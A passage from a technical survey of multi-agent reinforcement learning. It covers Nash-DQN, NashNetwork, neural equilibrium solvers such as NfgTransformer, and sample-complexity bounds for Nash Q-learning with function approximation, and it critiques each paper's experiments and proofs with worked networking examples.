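If agent 2 plays $\mu_2$, then $d_2 = 0$ and the derivative is zero only at $d_1 = 0$. Since $p_{11}$ is positive, this point is a maximum, so $\mu_1$ is agent 1's best reply. The same argument works for agent 2. When both play these actions, every term of $A_1$ is zero and $Q_1 = V_1$. The network therefore outputs an equilibrium of its own stage game and the value of that equilibrium, whatever the network's weights are.

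For example, suppose two transmitters have equilibrium powers of 2 and 3. For transmitter 1, let $V_1 = 10$, $p_{11} = 1$, $p_{12} = 0.5$, $p_{22} = 0$ and $\psi = -2$. If transmitter 2 uses power 3, transmitter 1's payoff is $10 - (u_1 - 2)^2$, which reaches its maximum of 10 at $u_1 = 2$. If transmitter 2 raises its power to 4, transmitter 1's best reply falls to 1.5 and its maximum payoff falls to 8.25.

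For each observed transition to a next state $x'$, training reduces the squared error

$$\big[\,V_i(x) + A_i(x,u) - r_i - \gamma V_i(x')\,\big]^2,$$

summed over the agents. Ordinary Nash Q-learning would have to solve a game at $x'$, but here the network simply outputs $V_i(x')$. If both transmitters use power 3, for instance, then $A_1 = -1$ and the predicted return is 9. With a reward of 1.2, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $V_1(x') = 9$, the target is 9.3, so gradient descent raises the prediction. To explore, the agents add random noise to their equilibrium actions.

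The number of outputs also stays manageable. With $n$ agents, each agent's advantage has $n(n+1)/2$ quadratic coefficients and $n-1$ linear ones. Including $V_i$ and $\mu_i$, this makes 66 outputs per agent for ten agents, whereas a Q-network with four actions per agent needs about a million. Casgrain and colleagues use a simpler form when it doesn't matter to an agent which of the others takes which action. This form has four coefficients per agent, however many agents there are. If the agents also have the same preferences, they can all use the same set of functions.

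### Games that don't fit the quadratic form

But the quadratic form rules out many games. It makes each agent's payoff a concave function of its own action, with a single peak, so no agent needs to randomize. The game between the monitor and the intruder doesn't fit, because its only equilibrium is mixed. The game in which two nodes take turns on a channel doesn't fit either, because it has several equilibria and the network outputs only one action per agent in each state.

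The form is also only a local approximation around $\mu$. If an agent's true payoff has a second, higher peak far from $\mu$, training could settle on an action that the agent could improve on only by making a large change. The agents would then not be at a Nash equilibrium of the real game.

Casgrain and colleagues say that concavity makes the equilibrium unique, but uniqueness needs a further condition. If $p_{12} = -p_{11}$ for agent 1 and the same relation holds for agent 2's corresponding coefficients, each agent's best reply is to deviate by exactly as much as the other does, so every pair of equal deviations is an equilibrium. This happens only for special values of the coefficients.

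### The trading test

Casgrain and colleagues tested Nash-DQN on a simulated market in which five agents trade one asset over five hours, choosing how fast to buy or sell at ten decision points. The price tends to return to 10, but the agents' combined trades push it up or down, with some of the effect permanent and some temporary. Each agent pays trading costs and a penalty for anything it still holds at the end.

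Nobody knows the exact equilibrium of this game, so the benchmark was fictitious play combined with DDPG, a standard single-agent algorithm for continuous actions. In each round, DDPG trains one agent against the other four, and all five then adopt the new policy. (As written, the algorithm responds only to the latest policy and not to an average of past ones, so it is closer to what the last section called self-play.)

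The two methods learned policies that looked almost the same. To compare them further, Casgrain and colleagues had one agent switch to the other method's policy while the other four kept theirs. They averaged the rewards over 1,000 simulated trading sessions and repeated this 100 times. Switching in either direction made no statistically significant difference to the average.

This is weak evidence that the agents had found an equilibrium. If two policies are nearly the same, switching between them changes little, whether or not either is an equilibrium. A better test would train a new agent to exploit four copies of the Nash-DQN policy, as Ding and colleagues did in their games. The agents also faced little randomness, because under the published settings random shocks would move the price by only about 0.02 over a whole session.

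Casgrain and colleagues argue that Nash-DQN is data efficient because one round of fictitious play takes about as many resources as all of Nash-DQN's training, and fictitious play needs many rounds. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. They give no learning curve and no count of the samples each method needed, and they didn't compare Nash-DQN with a tabular method.

Minimizing the error alone sometimes gave inaccurate policies, because the coefficient $\psi$ was on a different scale from the others. Adding a penalty on its size improved the results considerably. But $\psi$ describes how much an agent gains or loses when the others change their actions, so a heavy penalty could understate real effects in a system where neighbours strongly affect one another.

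### Learning the strategies alongside the values

When agents choose from a list of actions and may need to randomize, the values alone don't always determine the strategies. *Learning Nash Equilibrium for General-Sum Markov Games from Batch Data* (Pérolat, Strub and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2006 proof by Martin Zinkevich and colleagues that no algorithm based only on value functions can find a stationary equilibrium in general-sum games. In a turn-based game, for example, the player to move may have two actions with equal Q-values. Those values don't show how often the player should choose each action, but the other players' best replies may depend on those frequencies.

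Their method, NashNetwork, therefore gives each player two neural networks. A Q-network estimates values, and a strategy network outputs a probability for each action. Training tries to make two equations hold for every player $i$ and state $s$, where $v_i$ is the player's estimated value and $\pi$ is the joint strategy:

$$v_i(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_i + \gamma v_i(s')\big], \qquad v_i(s) = \max_{a_i}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{-i}}\big[r_i + \gamma v_i(s')\big].$$

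If the left equation holds everywhere, $v_i$ is what player $i$ earns when everyone follows $\pi$. If the right equation holds everywhere, $v_i$ is what player $i$ would earn with its best reply to the others. If both hold, no player can gain by switching strategies, so $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium. A Bellman residual is the difference between the two sides of one of these equations, and NashNetwork adjusts all the networks together to make the residuals small.

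If the monitor and the intruder each pick channel A half the time in the one-shot game, the monitor earns 1.5 on average but could earn 2 by always picking A. No single value equals both payoffs, and the best compromise, 1.75, leaves a residual of 0.25 in each equation. Training can reduce these residuals by having the monitor pick A more often, or by having the intruder pick A less often, which makes A less attractive to the monitor. Training therefore adjusts one player's strategy partly to remove another player's reason to deviate. A mixed equilibrium requires this adjustment, but one program then has to train all the players together.

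Pérolat and colleagues proved that the average amount players could gain by unilaterally changing strategy is at most a constant times the overall size of the residuals, so small residuals guarantee a strategy close to equilibrium. With squared errors and $\gamma = 0.9$, the constant is at least $\sqrt{2}/(1-0.9)$, or about 14, and it is larger if the training data rarely include the states that matter. The guarantee applies to an average over states and players, so one player could still gain a lot in a rarely visited state. Gradient descent may also get stuck before the residuals are small, because the loss isn't convex.

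### What NashNetwork achieved

Pérolat and colleagues tested NashNetwork on randomly generated games with 100 states, five actions, and one, two or five players. Each player had its own target state and earned more the closer the game was to it, so players with nearby targets could cooperate, while others had conflicting goals. The networks learned from a fixed batch of 2,500 random transitions rather than by playing the game. Learning from a fixed batch is useful where exploring a live system would be expensive or risky.

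The games were small enough to compute every player's best response exactly. After training, switching to a best response would increase a player's return by no more than 8% on average. The results were about as good with five players as with two.

These tests show that strategy networks can work in general-sum games, but the tests avoid most of the difficulties of scale. The games have only 500 state-action pairs, and each pair appears about five times in the batch, so a table would be practical. The games are also turn-based, so computing an exact expectation requires summing over only five actions. If five players each chose among five actions at the same time, the sum would cover 3,125 joint actions.

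NashNetwork also needed many samples, tended to overfit, and gave less conclusive results in games with random transitions. Random transitions bias the loss. Suppose an action earns no immediate reward and leads equally often to a state worth 0 and a state worth 10. Ignoring discounting, the action's correct value is 5, but every observed transition has a squared error of 25. Gradient descent can reduce this error by moving the values of the two next states towards each other, even though both are correct.

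A program can remove the bias by drawing two independent next states from the same starting point, which requires a simulator, or by learning a model of the transitions. The Nash-DQN loss, as written, has the same bias because it adjusts $V_i$ at both the current and the next state, though this probably mattered little in a market with almost no random movement.

### Predicting the equilibrium of a one-shot game

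A network that predicts equilibria could replace the solver without changing the rest of Nash Q-learning. In *Is Nash Equilibrium Approximator Learnable?*, Duan, Huang and colleagues (2021) studied a simple network of this kind, which takes a game's payoffs as input and outputs a mixed strategy for each player.

Training such a network to copy the answers from many solved games can fail when games have several equilibria. In the channel game, suppose half the answers have node 1 going first and half have node 2 going first. A network that averages them would have each node go half the time, which is not an equilibrium.

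Duan and colleagues instead trained the network to minimize the most that any player could gain by switching:

$$L(\sigma, u) = \max_i \max_{a_i}\big[\,u_i(a_i,\sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma)\,\big],$$

where $u$ contains the payoffs and $\sigma$ the predicted strategies. This loss, also called the Nash gap, is zero exactly when the strategies are a Nash equilibrium, and computing it requires no solved examples. In the power game, the loss is 2 when both transmitters use low power and 0 when both use high power.

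The loss also changes smoothly, whereas an exact equilibrium can jump when a payoff changes slightly. If no payoff changes by more than $\delta$, the loss of a given strategy changes by at most $2\delta$. Duan and colleagues used this to prove that equilibrium prediction is learnable, meaning that with enough training games, the network's average loss on new games from the same source is close to the lowest that its type of network can achieve.

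That lowest loss may still be large, so the theorem doesn't contradict the PPAD results. Under a slightly stronger hardness assumption, no network of moderate size can find accurate equilibria for every large game, however long it is trained. A network can still do well on the kinds of games it was trained on.

Duan and colleagues generated 20,000 games in each of several standard classes, such as price competition and majority voting. Each player had 300 actions in the two-player games, 30 in the three-player games and 15 in the four-player games. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the average loss on new games was below 0.001 in every class. In two-player majority voting it was about 0.000006, compared with 0.47 for random strategies.

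The network solved each set of 200 two-player test games in under half a second, excluding training time. The fastest conventional method took between 1 and 44 seconds to reach the same accuracy, depending on the class of game. Two conventional solvers also finished sooner when they started from the network's predictions.

Some of these classes are easier than their size suggests. In the usual version of the traveller's dilemma, one of the five two-player classes, both players ask for the minimum at equilibrium, so a network could do well by giving the same answer every time.

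### Using fewer outputs and many more games

*Turbocharging Solution Concepts* (Marris, Gemp and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Neural Equilibrium Solver, a network designed to solve any game of a given size. It finds correlated and coarse correlated equilibria. These also yield Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games, but in other games the agents need a shared signal to play the equilibria it finds.

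For a coarse correlated equilibrium, the network doesn't output a probability for every joint action. It outputs just one non-negative weight $\alpha_i(a_i')$ for each agent and action, or 40 for ten nodes with four actions each. In the simplest version, a formula turns these weights into the probabilities:

$$\sigma(\mathbf{a}) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_i \sum_{a_i'} \alpha_i(a_i')\,\big[\,G_i(a_i',\mathbf{a}_{-i}) - G_i(\mathbf{a})\,\big]\Big).$$

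The bracketed term is the change in agent $i$'s payoff $G_i$ from switching to $a_i'$. A larger weight makes a joint action less likely if the switch would raise that payoff, and more likely if the switch would lower it.

In the channel game, the only temptation that matters is to always go, so we give both nodes the same weight $\alpha$ on going and set the other weights to zero. The formula gives relative probabilities of 1 for both nodes going, $e^{3\alpha}$ for each of the two orders, and $e^{-10\alpha}$ for both waiting. The training loss is the logarithm of the sum of these four numbers, which is smallest at $\alpha \approx 0.039$. This gives probabilities of about 25% for both going, 29% for each order, and 17% for both waiting. Each node earns about 2.29, the same as it would earn by always going, so it has no reason to ignore the signal.

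A fair coin would give each node 4. The simplest version does worse because it chooses the equilibrium closest to picking joint actions uniformly at random. Marris and colleagues can favour better equilibria by adding the total payoff to the exponent. Each version's objective has a unique solution, which avoids the problem of conflicting answers.

The remaining error is the sum of what the players could each gain by ignoring the signal, with payoffs scaled to a typical size of about 1.

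| Actions per player, two players | Uniformly random play | Neural Equilibrium Solver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.101 | 0.027 |
| 8 | 1.004 | 0.016 |
| 16 | 0.886 | 0.017 |
| 32 | 0.738 | 0.022 |
| 64 | 0.586 | 0.029 |

The network solved a batch of 4,096 games in 0.0025 seconds, or about 0.6 microseconds per game, while a conventional solver took about 0.05 seconds for a single game. At the network's speed, the 1.9 billion stage games in the NASH_DQN estimate would take about 20 minutes instead of 33 days on one processor core.

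Networks trained on one size of game can fail on another. A network trained on games with eight actions per player found equilibria with essentially no error in games with 16, 32 and 64 actions, though with 16 it often found a different equilibrium from the one it was supposed to choose. In games with four actions, its error was 4.4, much worse than random play.

The larger obstacle for networked systems is that the neural network, like a solver, still has to take every payoff in the stage game as input. Marris and colleagues suggest that future versions could use games where each agent's payoff depends on only a few other agents.

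### The benefits and costs of symmetry

The order in which a game lists its actions doesn't matter, so if two channels swap labels, their probabilities should swap and nothing else should change. Marris and colleagues built this property, called equivariance, into their network by using operations such as averages and maxima over actions. The network is also equivariant to the order of the players when they all have the same number of actions. Training on one game with two players and eight actions each therefore covers about 3.3 billion relabelled versions of it.

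Duan, Ma and Deng (2023), in *Are Equivariant Equilibrium Approximators Beneficial?*, proved that equivariance lowers the bound on how many training games a network needs. They also showed that it prevents the network from outputting some equilibria. Suppose two devices each earn 1 if they choose the same channel, A or B, and 0 otherwise. Swapping the channel labels for both devices leaves the game unchanged, so an equivariant network's output must also stay unchanged. But the swap exchanges each device's probabilities of choosing A and B, so both probabilities must be one half. The devices then match only half the time, although both choosing A, or both choosing B, is an equilibrium with twice the expected payoff.

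The loss can be much larger with three actions. In another of the paper's examples, the best equilibrium has a total payoff of 2, while the only one an equivariant network can output has a total payoff arbitrarily close to zero. Correlated equilibria avoid this problem because a shared signal can select A or B while treating them equally.

Treating the players alike has a similar effect in the channel game. The network must give both nodes the same strategy, so it can output only the mixed equilibrium, whose total payoff is less than half that of either fixed order. Slightly unequal payoffs wouldn't help much, because neural networks of this kind respond smoothly to their inputs.

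### General-sum games with three players

*NfgTransformer* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2024) applies a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, to finding Nash equilibria in general-sum games. It represents each action by a list of numbers, initially all zero, and refines these lists in a series of blocks. For every joint action, each block combines the lists for the players' actions with their payoffs. It then updates each action's list using all the joint actions that contain that action, and updates the lists again using one another. After the last block, the network turns each action's list into a probability.

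They trained it to minimize the Nash gap on games sampled from the whole range of possible strategic situations, again with a typical payoff size of 1. These are the average gaps:

| Method | 2 players, 16 actions each | 2 players, 64 actions each | 3 players, 8 actions each | 3 players, 16 actions each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain neural network | 0.391 | 0.325 | 0.174 | 0.138 |
| Neural Equilibrium Solver | 0.083 | 0.164 | 0.148 | 0.114 |
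| NfgTransformer, 2 blocks | 0.209 | 0.167 | 0.127 | 0.077 |
| NfgTransformer, 8 blocks | 0.031 | 0.050 | 0.041 | 0.030 |

Adding blocks helped much more than lengthening the lists of numbers, which suggests that the network works towards an equilibrium step by step, as a conventional solver does. The plain network did badly even with 16 actions per player, although a similar network had almost no error on 300-action games from a few standard classes. The two sets of games have different payoff scales, but the variety of the games probably matters more than their size.

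The NfgTransformer can also handle games with missing payoffs, which is useful for Q-learning because agents may never have tried most joint actions. Liu and colleagues tested this on two-player zero-sum games whose payoffs were generated from a few hidden numbers per action. In the simplest of these games, the network predicted the missing payoffs almost perfectly after seeing 10% of the joint actions. It can't do this when the payoffs have no pattern, because the payoffs it has seen are then no help in predicting the rest.

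The largest three-player games have 4,096 joint actions. A stage game with ten nodes and four actions each has 256 times as many, and the NfgTransformer has to process all 1,048,576 in every block.

### Putting predictions inside Q-learning

Liu and colleagues wrote that reviving methods like Nash Q-learning with deep networks had been "challenging, if not impossible", because these methods must solve a game between gradient updates. Their network and the Neural Equilibrium Solver could replace that solving step, and Marris and colleagues list Nash Q-learning among the solver's possible uses. But both groups tested their networks only on separate one-shot games. In 2021, Xidong Feng and colleagues put a learned equilibrium network inside a training loop, but the loop was PSRO, which solves games between whole policies rather than a stage game at each state.

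Deep versions of Nash Q-learning, including NASH_DQN, have generally kept a solver. The Diplomacy method mentioned earlier, from *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), replaces the joint-action Q-values with a value function but still relies on the equilibrium step. In work on simulated cyber defence, a policy network is trained on equilibria that a solver finds.

More recent work on equilibrium prediction also combines networks with other algorithms. *Transformers as Game Players* (2024) trains transformers on records of learning algorithms playing two-player zero-sum games. After training on 20 games, the transformers approached equilibrium in new games about as well as the algorithms they imitated. *The Right Solver at the Right Time* (2026) uses NfgTransformer predictions as starting points for conventional solvers. Better predictions helped mainly on typical games, while adjusting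 the solver as it ran helped more on the hardest ones.

The stage games given to a pre-trained network would also change as the Q-learning agents learn. Stage games from one system are probably more alike than randomly chosen games, which should help, but a network trained on games from early in learning might still do badly on later ones. Marris and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium network could keep training alongside the learning algorithm.

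Even a very small Nash gap doesn't guarantee a good Q-learning target in a general-sum game. Suppose agent 1 is almost indifferent between two actions, one of which gives agent 2 a payoff of 0.5 and the other a payoff of 1. Agent 1 has almost nothing to gain by switching, so any mixture of the two has a tiny gap. But agent 2's value could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, and its Q-value would move towards the value of whichever mixture the network happened to produce.

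In two-player zero-sum games, a small gap does guarantee a nearly correct value, but the errors can still add up. The Neural Equilibrium Solver has an average gap of 0.016 with eight actions per player, so its value for a typical zero-sum game is off by at most about that much. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of that size in every state could accumulate to about 1.6, which is more than the typical size of a payoff.

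## How much experience does function approximation save?

The networks in the last two sections save memory and computing time. In a live system, experience may be scarcer than both, because every sample requires a step of real operation. Function approximation can reduce the number of samples needed, since one observation improves the estimates for many states.

Suppose a node's value in the ten-node network is a weighted sum of the ten queue lengths plus a constant. A table has to estimate 59,049 numbers, one for each state, but the formula has only 11. When least squares fits $d$ weights to $n$ noisy observations, the average squared error due to noise is proportional to $d/n$. The formula therefore needs about 5,400 times fewer observations than the table for the same accuracy. But if the value isn't a weighted sum of queue lengths, the formula also has an error that no amount of data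 can remove.

For other kinds of function, if the class of candidates $F$ is finite, the number of observations needed to find a good one grows with $\log|F|$ and doesn't depend directly on the number of states. The growth is this slow because each new observation reduces the chance that a bad candidate still fits.

### Nash Q-learning with linear features

Pedro Cisneros-Velarde and Sanmi Koyejo applied this idea to Nash Q-learning in *Finite-sample Guarantees for Nash Q-learning with Linear Function Approximation*. They describe each state and joint action by a list of $d$ known numbers, the features $\phi(s,\mathbf{a})$. They then assume that rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in these features:

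$$r_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = \phi(s,\mathbf{a})^\top\theta_i, \qquad P(s' \mid s,\mathbf{a}) = \phi(s,\mathbf{a})^\top\mu(s').$$

The agents don't know $\theta_i$ or $\mu$, and both can differ from one step of the episode to the next. The second equation is the stronger assumption. It implies that the expected value of the next state is also linear in the features, whatever values $V(s')$ the next states have, because $\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,\mathbf{a})V(s') = \phi(s,\mathbf{a})^\top\sum_{s'}\mu(s')V(s')$. Every Q-function therefore equals $\phi(s,\mathbf{a})^\top w$ for some list $w$ of $d$ weights.

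Their algorithm, NQOVI, fits these weights before each episode, working backwards from the last step. At each step of the episode, it runs a regression on all past transitions from that step:

$$w_i = \Lambda^{-1}\sum_\tau \phi_\tau\big[\,r_{i,\tau} + \mathrm{Nash}_i\big(Q_1(s'_\tau),\dots,Q_n(s'_\tau)\big)\big], \qquad \Lambda = I + \sum_\tau \phi_\tau\phi_\tau^\top.$$

The bracket is the usual Nash Q-learning target without discounting, and $\Lambda$ records which features the agents have already explored. The estimate also includes a bonus for unfamiliar joint actions, and NQOVI caps it at the episode length $H$:

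$$Q_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = \min\Big\{\phi^\top w_i + \beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi},\; H\Big\}.$$

With one feature per table entry, the square root is $1/\sqrt{1+N}$, where $N$ is the number of visits to that entry. With shared features, experience with some joint actions carries over to others. Suppose there are two features, and the agents have seen $(1,0)$ 99 times and $(0,1)$ three times. An untried joint action with features $(0.6, 0.8)$ gets a bonus of $0.40\beta$, whereas an untried entry in a table would get the full $\beta$.

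To measure performance, Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo take the most that any agent could gain in each episode by switching to a best response, and add this up over $K$ episodes. They show that the total, the regret, is at most about $\sqrt{d^3H^5K}$. The average gain is then at most $\varepsilon$ after about

$$K = \frac{d^3H^5}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ episodes.}$$

The best comparable single-agent method the paper cites needs $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, so learning an equilibrium takes $H$ times as many episodes as learning to act alone. Unlike Hu and Wellman's theorem, the result doesn't require every stage game to have a global optimum or a saddle point. But it is a weaker kind of result, since it concerns the average over all the policies played and doesn't guarantee that the policies converge.

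The bound measures only experience and assumes that a solver supplies an exact equilibrium whenever the algorithm needs one. The algorithm needs many, because each regression target requires an equilibrium at a different next state, and the Q-functions change every episode. With ten steps per episode, the thousandth episode alone requires solving about 9,000 stage games, and solving a stage game is PPAD-hard in general.

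The proof may also have a gap. To control the regression error, it bounds the number of value functions that could arise, but it counts them with the other agents' strategies held fixed. In the algorithm, those strategies depend on the same data, and an equilibrium can jump when the Q-values change slightly. If the gap is real, the theorem needs a further assumption, such as a solver whose output changes smoothly with the Q-values.

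### What the number of features hides

The formula no longer includes the number of states or joint actions explicitly, but $d$ can depend on both. A table is the special case with one feature per entry, so $d = |S| \times |A_1| \times \cdots \times |A_n|$. For the two-node network, $d$ is 144. With ten steps per episode, this makes the linear bound about 23,000 times larger than the bound of $H^4|S|^2\prod_i|A_i|/\varepsilon^2$ for Multi-Nash-VI, the best tabular method that Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo compare with.

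In the ten-node network, a short list of features would save a great deal. With an error of 1 and ten steps per episode, the bounds are:

| Method | Features | Episodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-Nash-VI (table) | | $4 \times 10^{19}$ |
| NQOVI, 100 features in total | 100 | $10^{11}$ |
| NQOVI, ten state features with separate weights for each joint action | 10 million | $10^{26}$ |

The last row corresponds to a network with one output per joint action. It generalises across states but not across joint actions, and its bound is worse than the tabular method's.

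A list of 100 features is also unlikely to satisfy the linear assumption in a networked system. If transition probabilities are linear in $d$ features, their matrix has rank at most $d$. If the ten nodes don't affect one another, the matrix for the whole system is the Kronecker product of the nodes' own matrices, and its rank is the product of their ranks. If each node's queue has three levels and a matrix of rank 3, the system needs at least $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ features. The linear bound is then about $2 \times 10^{19}$ episodes, roughly half the tabular figure. The saving is small even in this very simple network because a linear model of the whole system can't use the independence of its parts.

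### The error of a deep minimax-Q network

Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo leave neural networks to future work. For two-player zero-sum games, *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* (2019) gives a bound for Minimax-DQN, which works much like NASH_DQN.

While the target network stays fixed, training the Q-network is an ordinary regression, so the analysis simplifies training to $K$ regressions in a row. For each one, the algorithm draws $n$ new, independent transitions from a fixed distribution $\sigma$, computes their targets with the previous network, and finds the network that fits those targets best.

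Let $Q^*$ be the equilibrium Q-function, and let $Q_K^*$ be what player 1's final policy earns against the best reply. The average difference between them is at most

$$C\,\frac{\phi_{\mu,\sigma}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,|A||B|\,(\log n)^{c}\,n^{-\kappa} \;+\; \frac{4\gamma^{K+1}}{(1-\gamma)^2}R_{\max},$$

where $C$ and $c$ are constants, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\phi_{\mu,\sigma}$ measures how well the data cover the game. (It has nothing to do with the features above.)

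The second term is the algorithmic error, which comes from stopping after finitely many regressions. Each regression multiplies it by $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, total rewards can reach 100, and this term falls below 1 after about 1,050 regressions. By the earlier estimate, NASH_DQN updated its target network up to 15,000 times in each video game, so this term would be negligible there.

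The first term is the statistical error from fitting a network to finite data, and the exponent $\kappa$ determines how quickly it falls. If the state consists of $r$ numbers and the functions to be learned have bounded slopes but no other helpful structure, $\kappa = 1/(2+r)$. Halving the error then takes $2^{2+r}$ times as much data, which is 4,096 times for ten queue lengths and about four million times for twenty. No regression method can achieve a better rate on such functions in general. If the functions are sums of one-variable pieces, however, $\kappa$ is $1/3$ for any $r$, and halving the error takes only eight times as much data. A neural network therefore saves experience to the extent that the values have a simple structure it can represent.

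The factor $|A||B|$ appears because the network has a separate output for every pair of actions. The theorem covers only two players, but a similar analysis for ten nodes with four actions each would presumably have a factor of about a million.

The coverage assumption is that $\phi_{\mu,\sigma}$ is finite, which roughly means that the training data must include every situation that any pair of policies could reach, in reasonable proportion. If two policies can keep the system in a set of situations that makes up one millionth of the data, then $\phi_{\mu,\sigma}$ is at least 1,000, and the statistical part of the bound grows in proportion. In a communication network, for example, a coordinated overload might almost never occur in ordinary data. The theorem also assumes that rewards and transitions are smooth enough for the network to fit each new target, and that training always finds the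 best fit, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee.

### Fewer samples, but no practical search

The coverage assumption leaves exploration to whoever supplies the data. Two 2021 papers on zero-sum games avoid this assumption with algorithms that choose what to explore, but neither is practical to run.

In *The Power of Exploiter* (2021), the learner keeps every Q-function in its class $F$ that fits the data about as well as the best one. In each episode it does the following:

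1. It picks the remaining Q-function with the highest equilibrium value for player 1, and player 1 plays the equilibrium policy of that function.
2. It works out the most damaging reply by player 2 that is consistent with the data.
3. The two policies play each other, and the learner discards Q-functions that no longer fit.

The second step deals with a problem that doesn't arise with one agent. An agent that acts on an overoptimistic estimate soon gets less reward than it expected, which corrects the estimate. With two players, a weak opponent may never punish player 1's mistakes, so they may never show up in the data. *Towards General Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar remedy called alternate optimism. This method chooses player 1's policy from the most optimistic model that fits the data and player 2's reply from the most pessimistic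 one.

If rewards over an episode add up to at most 1, the method in *The Power of Exploiter* needs about

$$\frac{H^2\,d_{\mathrm{BE}}\,\log(|F||G|)}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ episodes,}$$

where $G$ is a second class of functions, large enough to contain the update targets. The Bellman–Eluder dimension, $d_{\mathrm{BE}}$, limits how many times the learner can be surprised. It is the length of the longest sequence of situations in which some candidate has small errors on all the earlier ones and a large error on the next. For a table, it is about the number of entries, and for $d$ linear features it is about $d$. Some games have a huge number of possible observations that all correspond to a few underlying states, and for these a variant of the dimension is about the number of underlying states.

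The logarithm reduces the number of samples needed, but not the computation. A network with 100,000 weights, each stored in 8 bits, can represent up to $2^{800{,}000}$ functions. The natural logarithm of this number is only about 555,000. But the learner still has to find the most optimistic function among those that fit the data, and there are too many to check one by one. *The Power of Exploiter* describes finding an efficient general method as an open problem even for a single agent, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach gives up computational efficiency to save samples. The worked examples in *The Power of Exploiter* also don't include ordinary neural networks, whose Bellman–Eluder dimension could be very large.

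With linear features, an algorithm can avoid the search by adding a bonus to each estimate, as NQOVI does. *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (2020) keeps an upper estimate for one player and a lower estimate for the other. Together, the two estimates don't form a zero-sum game, so finding a Nash equilibrium would be hard. The players therefore follow a coarse correlated equilibrium, which a linear program can find. The drawback is a bound that grows with $d^3$, compared with $d^2$ for the exploiter method.

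### A separate function class for each agent

All these methods estimate values for joint actions. Many deep multi-agent systems instead give each agent a network that covers only that agent's own actions, and they often work surprisingly well. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (Cui, Zhang and Du, 2023) examines when this can succeed. In its setting, each agent $i$ has its own features $\phi_i(s,a_i)$ and estimates the value of its own action, averaged over the other agents' current behavior. In the ten-node network, one feature per table entry would require about 236,000 features per agent, compared with 62 billion for joint actions.

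A per-agent Q-value averages over the other agents' actions, so it changes whenever their policies do, which makes old data misleading. For example, a transition from last week shows how well high power worked given how the neighbours behaved then. NASH_DQN can reuse old transitions because each of its Q-values is for a specific combination of all agents' actions.

Cui and colleagues therefore store old policies instead of old data, a technique called policy replay. To learn about step $h$ of an episode, the agents follow a stored policy for the first $h-1$ steps, which takes them to a variety of states. The other agents use their current strategies at step $h$. The agents collect new data this way for every update, and each then adjusts its strategy at every state with a no-regret algorithm, much as in V-learning.

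With $m$ agents, at most $d$ features each, and $H$ steps, the method finds a coarse correlated equilibrium to within an error of $\varepsilon$ using about $m^4H^{10}d^4/\varepsilon^4$ samples. If $d$ stays the same, doubling the number of agents multiplies the number of samples by 16, whereas going from ten nodes to twenty multiplies the number of joint actions by about a million. But the bound is still $10^{18}$ samples for ten agents, ten features each, ten steps and an error of 1, and halving the error multiplies it by 16.

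Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency*, independently developed a similar method. The experience it needs grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, which is the best possible rate. Their bound also grows more slowly with $d$ and $H$, but it depends on the number of actions per agent, while the bound by Cui and colleagues grows at most logarithmically with that number.

Both methods reach coarse correlated equilibria in general games, so the agents need a shared random signal. The resulting policies depend only on the current state and step, unlike those of V-learning. Finding a Nash equilibrium still requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of agents in the worst case. Cui and colleagues reach Nash equilibria only in two-player zero-sum games and in Markov potential games.

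One potential game is close to a real networking problem. In a congestion game, each agent chooses a set of links, and its reward from each link depends on how many others use that link. With 20 links, an agent could have up to a million possible sets to choose from, but it needs only 20 features, one per link. For ten agents and an error of 0.1, with total rewards of at most 1, the bounds for finding a Nash equilibrium are:

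| Method | Bound for $F$ links | Samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier centralized method (2022) | $m^2F/\varepsilon^2$ | 200,000 |
| Earlier decentralized method (2022) | $m^{12}F^6/\varepsilon^6$ | $6 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Cui and colleagues, decentralized | $m^2F^2/\varepsilon^3$ | 40 million |

These are one-step games, though, so they have no queues that build up over time.

In games with many states, it is hard to ensure that each agent's features can represent its values whatever policies the others use during learning. Suppose a neighbour transmits only when an odd number of queues are full. The value of transmitting then depends on whether that number is odd or even, which a weighted sum of queue lengths can't represent. Wang and colleagues point out that the game becomes "essentially tabular" unless something restricts the agents' policies. Their theorem requires a good fit only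 when each agent picks the action with the highest linear score, while the policies in Cui and colleagues' method are generally more complex.

### Improvements since 2023

Later work has mostly refined these results. *RL in Markov Games with Independent Function Approximation* (2024) combines the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate with a bound that doesn't grow linearly with the number of actions. The result requires a simulator that can return to any state the agents have already visited. The bound includes the logarithm of the number of states, which grows only in proportion to the number of nodes, from about 11 for ten nodes to 22 for twenty.

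In the tabular case, *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (2024) gives $H^6S^2A_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ as the best known bound for coarse correlated equilibria that depend only on the current state and step. $A_{\max}$ is the largest number of actions any agent has. Both 2023 papers had already achieved the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate, improving on the $1/\varepsilon^3$ of the best earlier method.

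*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) extends per-agent linear features to robust games, in which the real system may differ somewhat from the one the agents trained on, as when agents learn in a simulator and then control real equipment. A 2025 method for robust games by Zheng and Lin used features of the whole joint action. The new method handles continuous states and works with either a simulator or ordinary play. Like the earlier results, it depends on features chosen in advance, whereas a neural network has to learn its own.

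### What the experiments have measured

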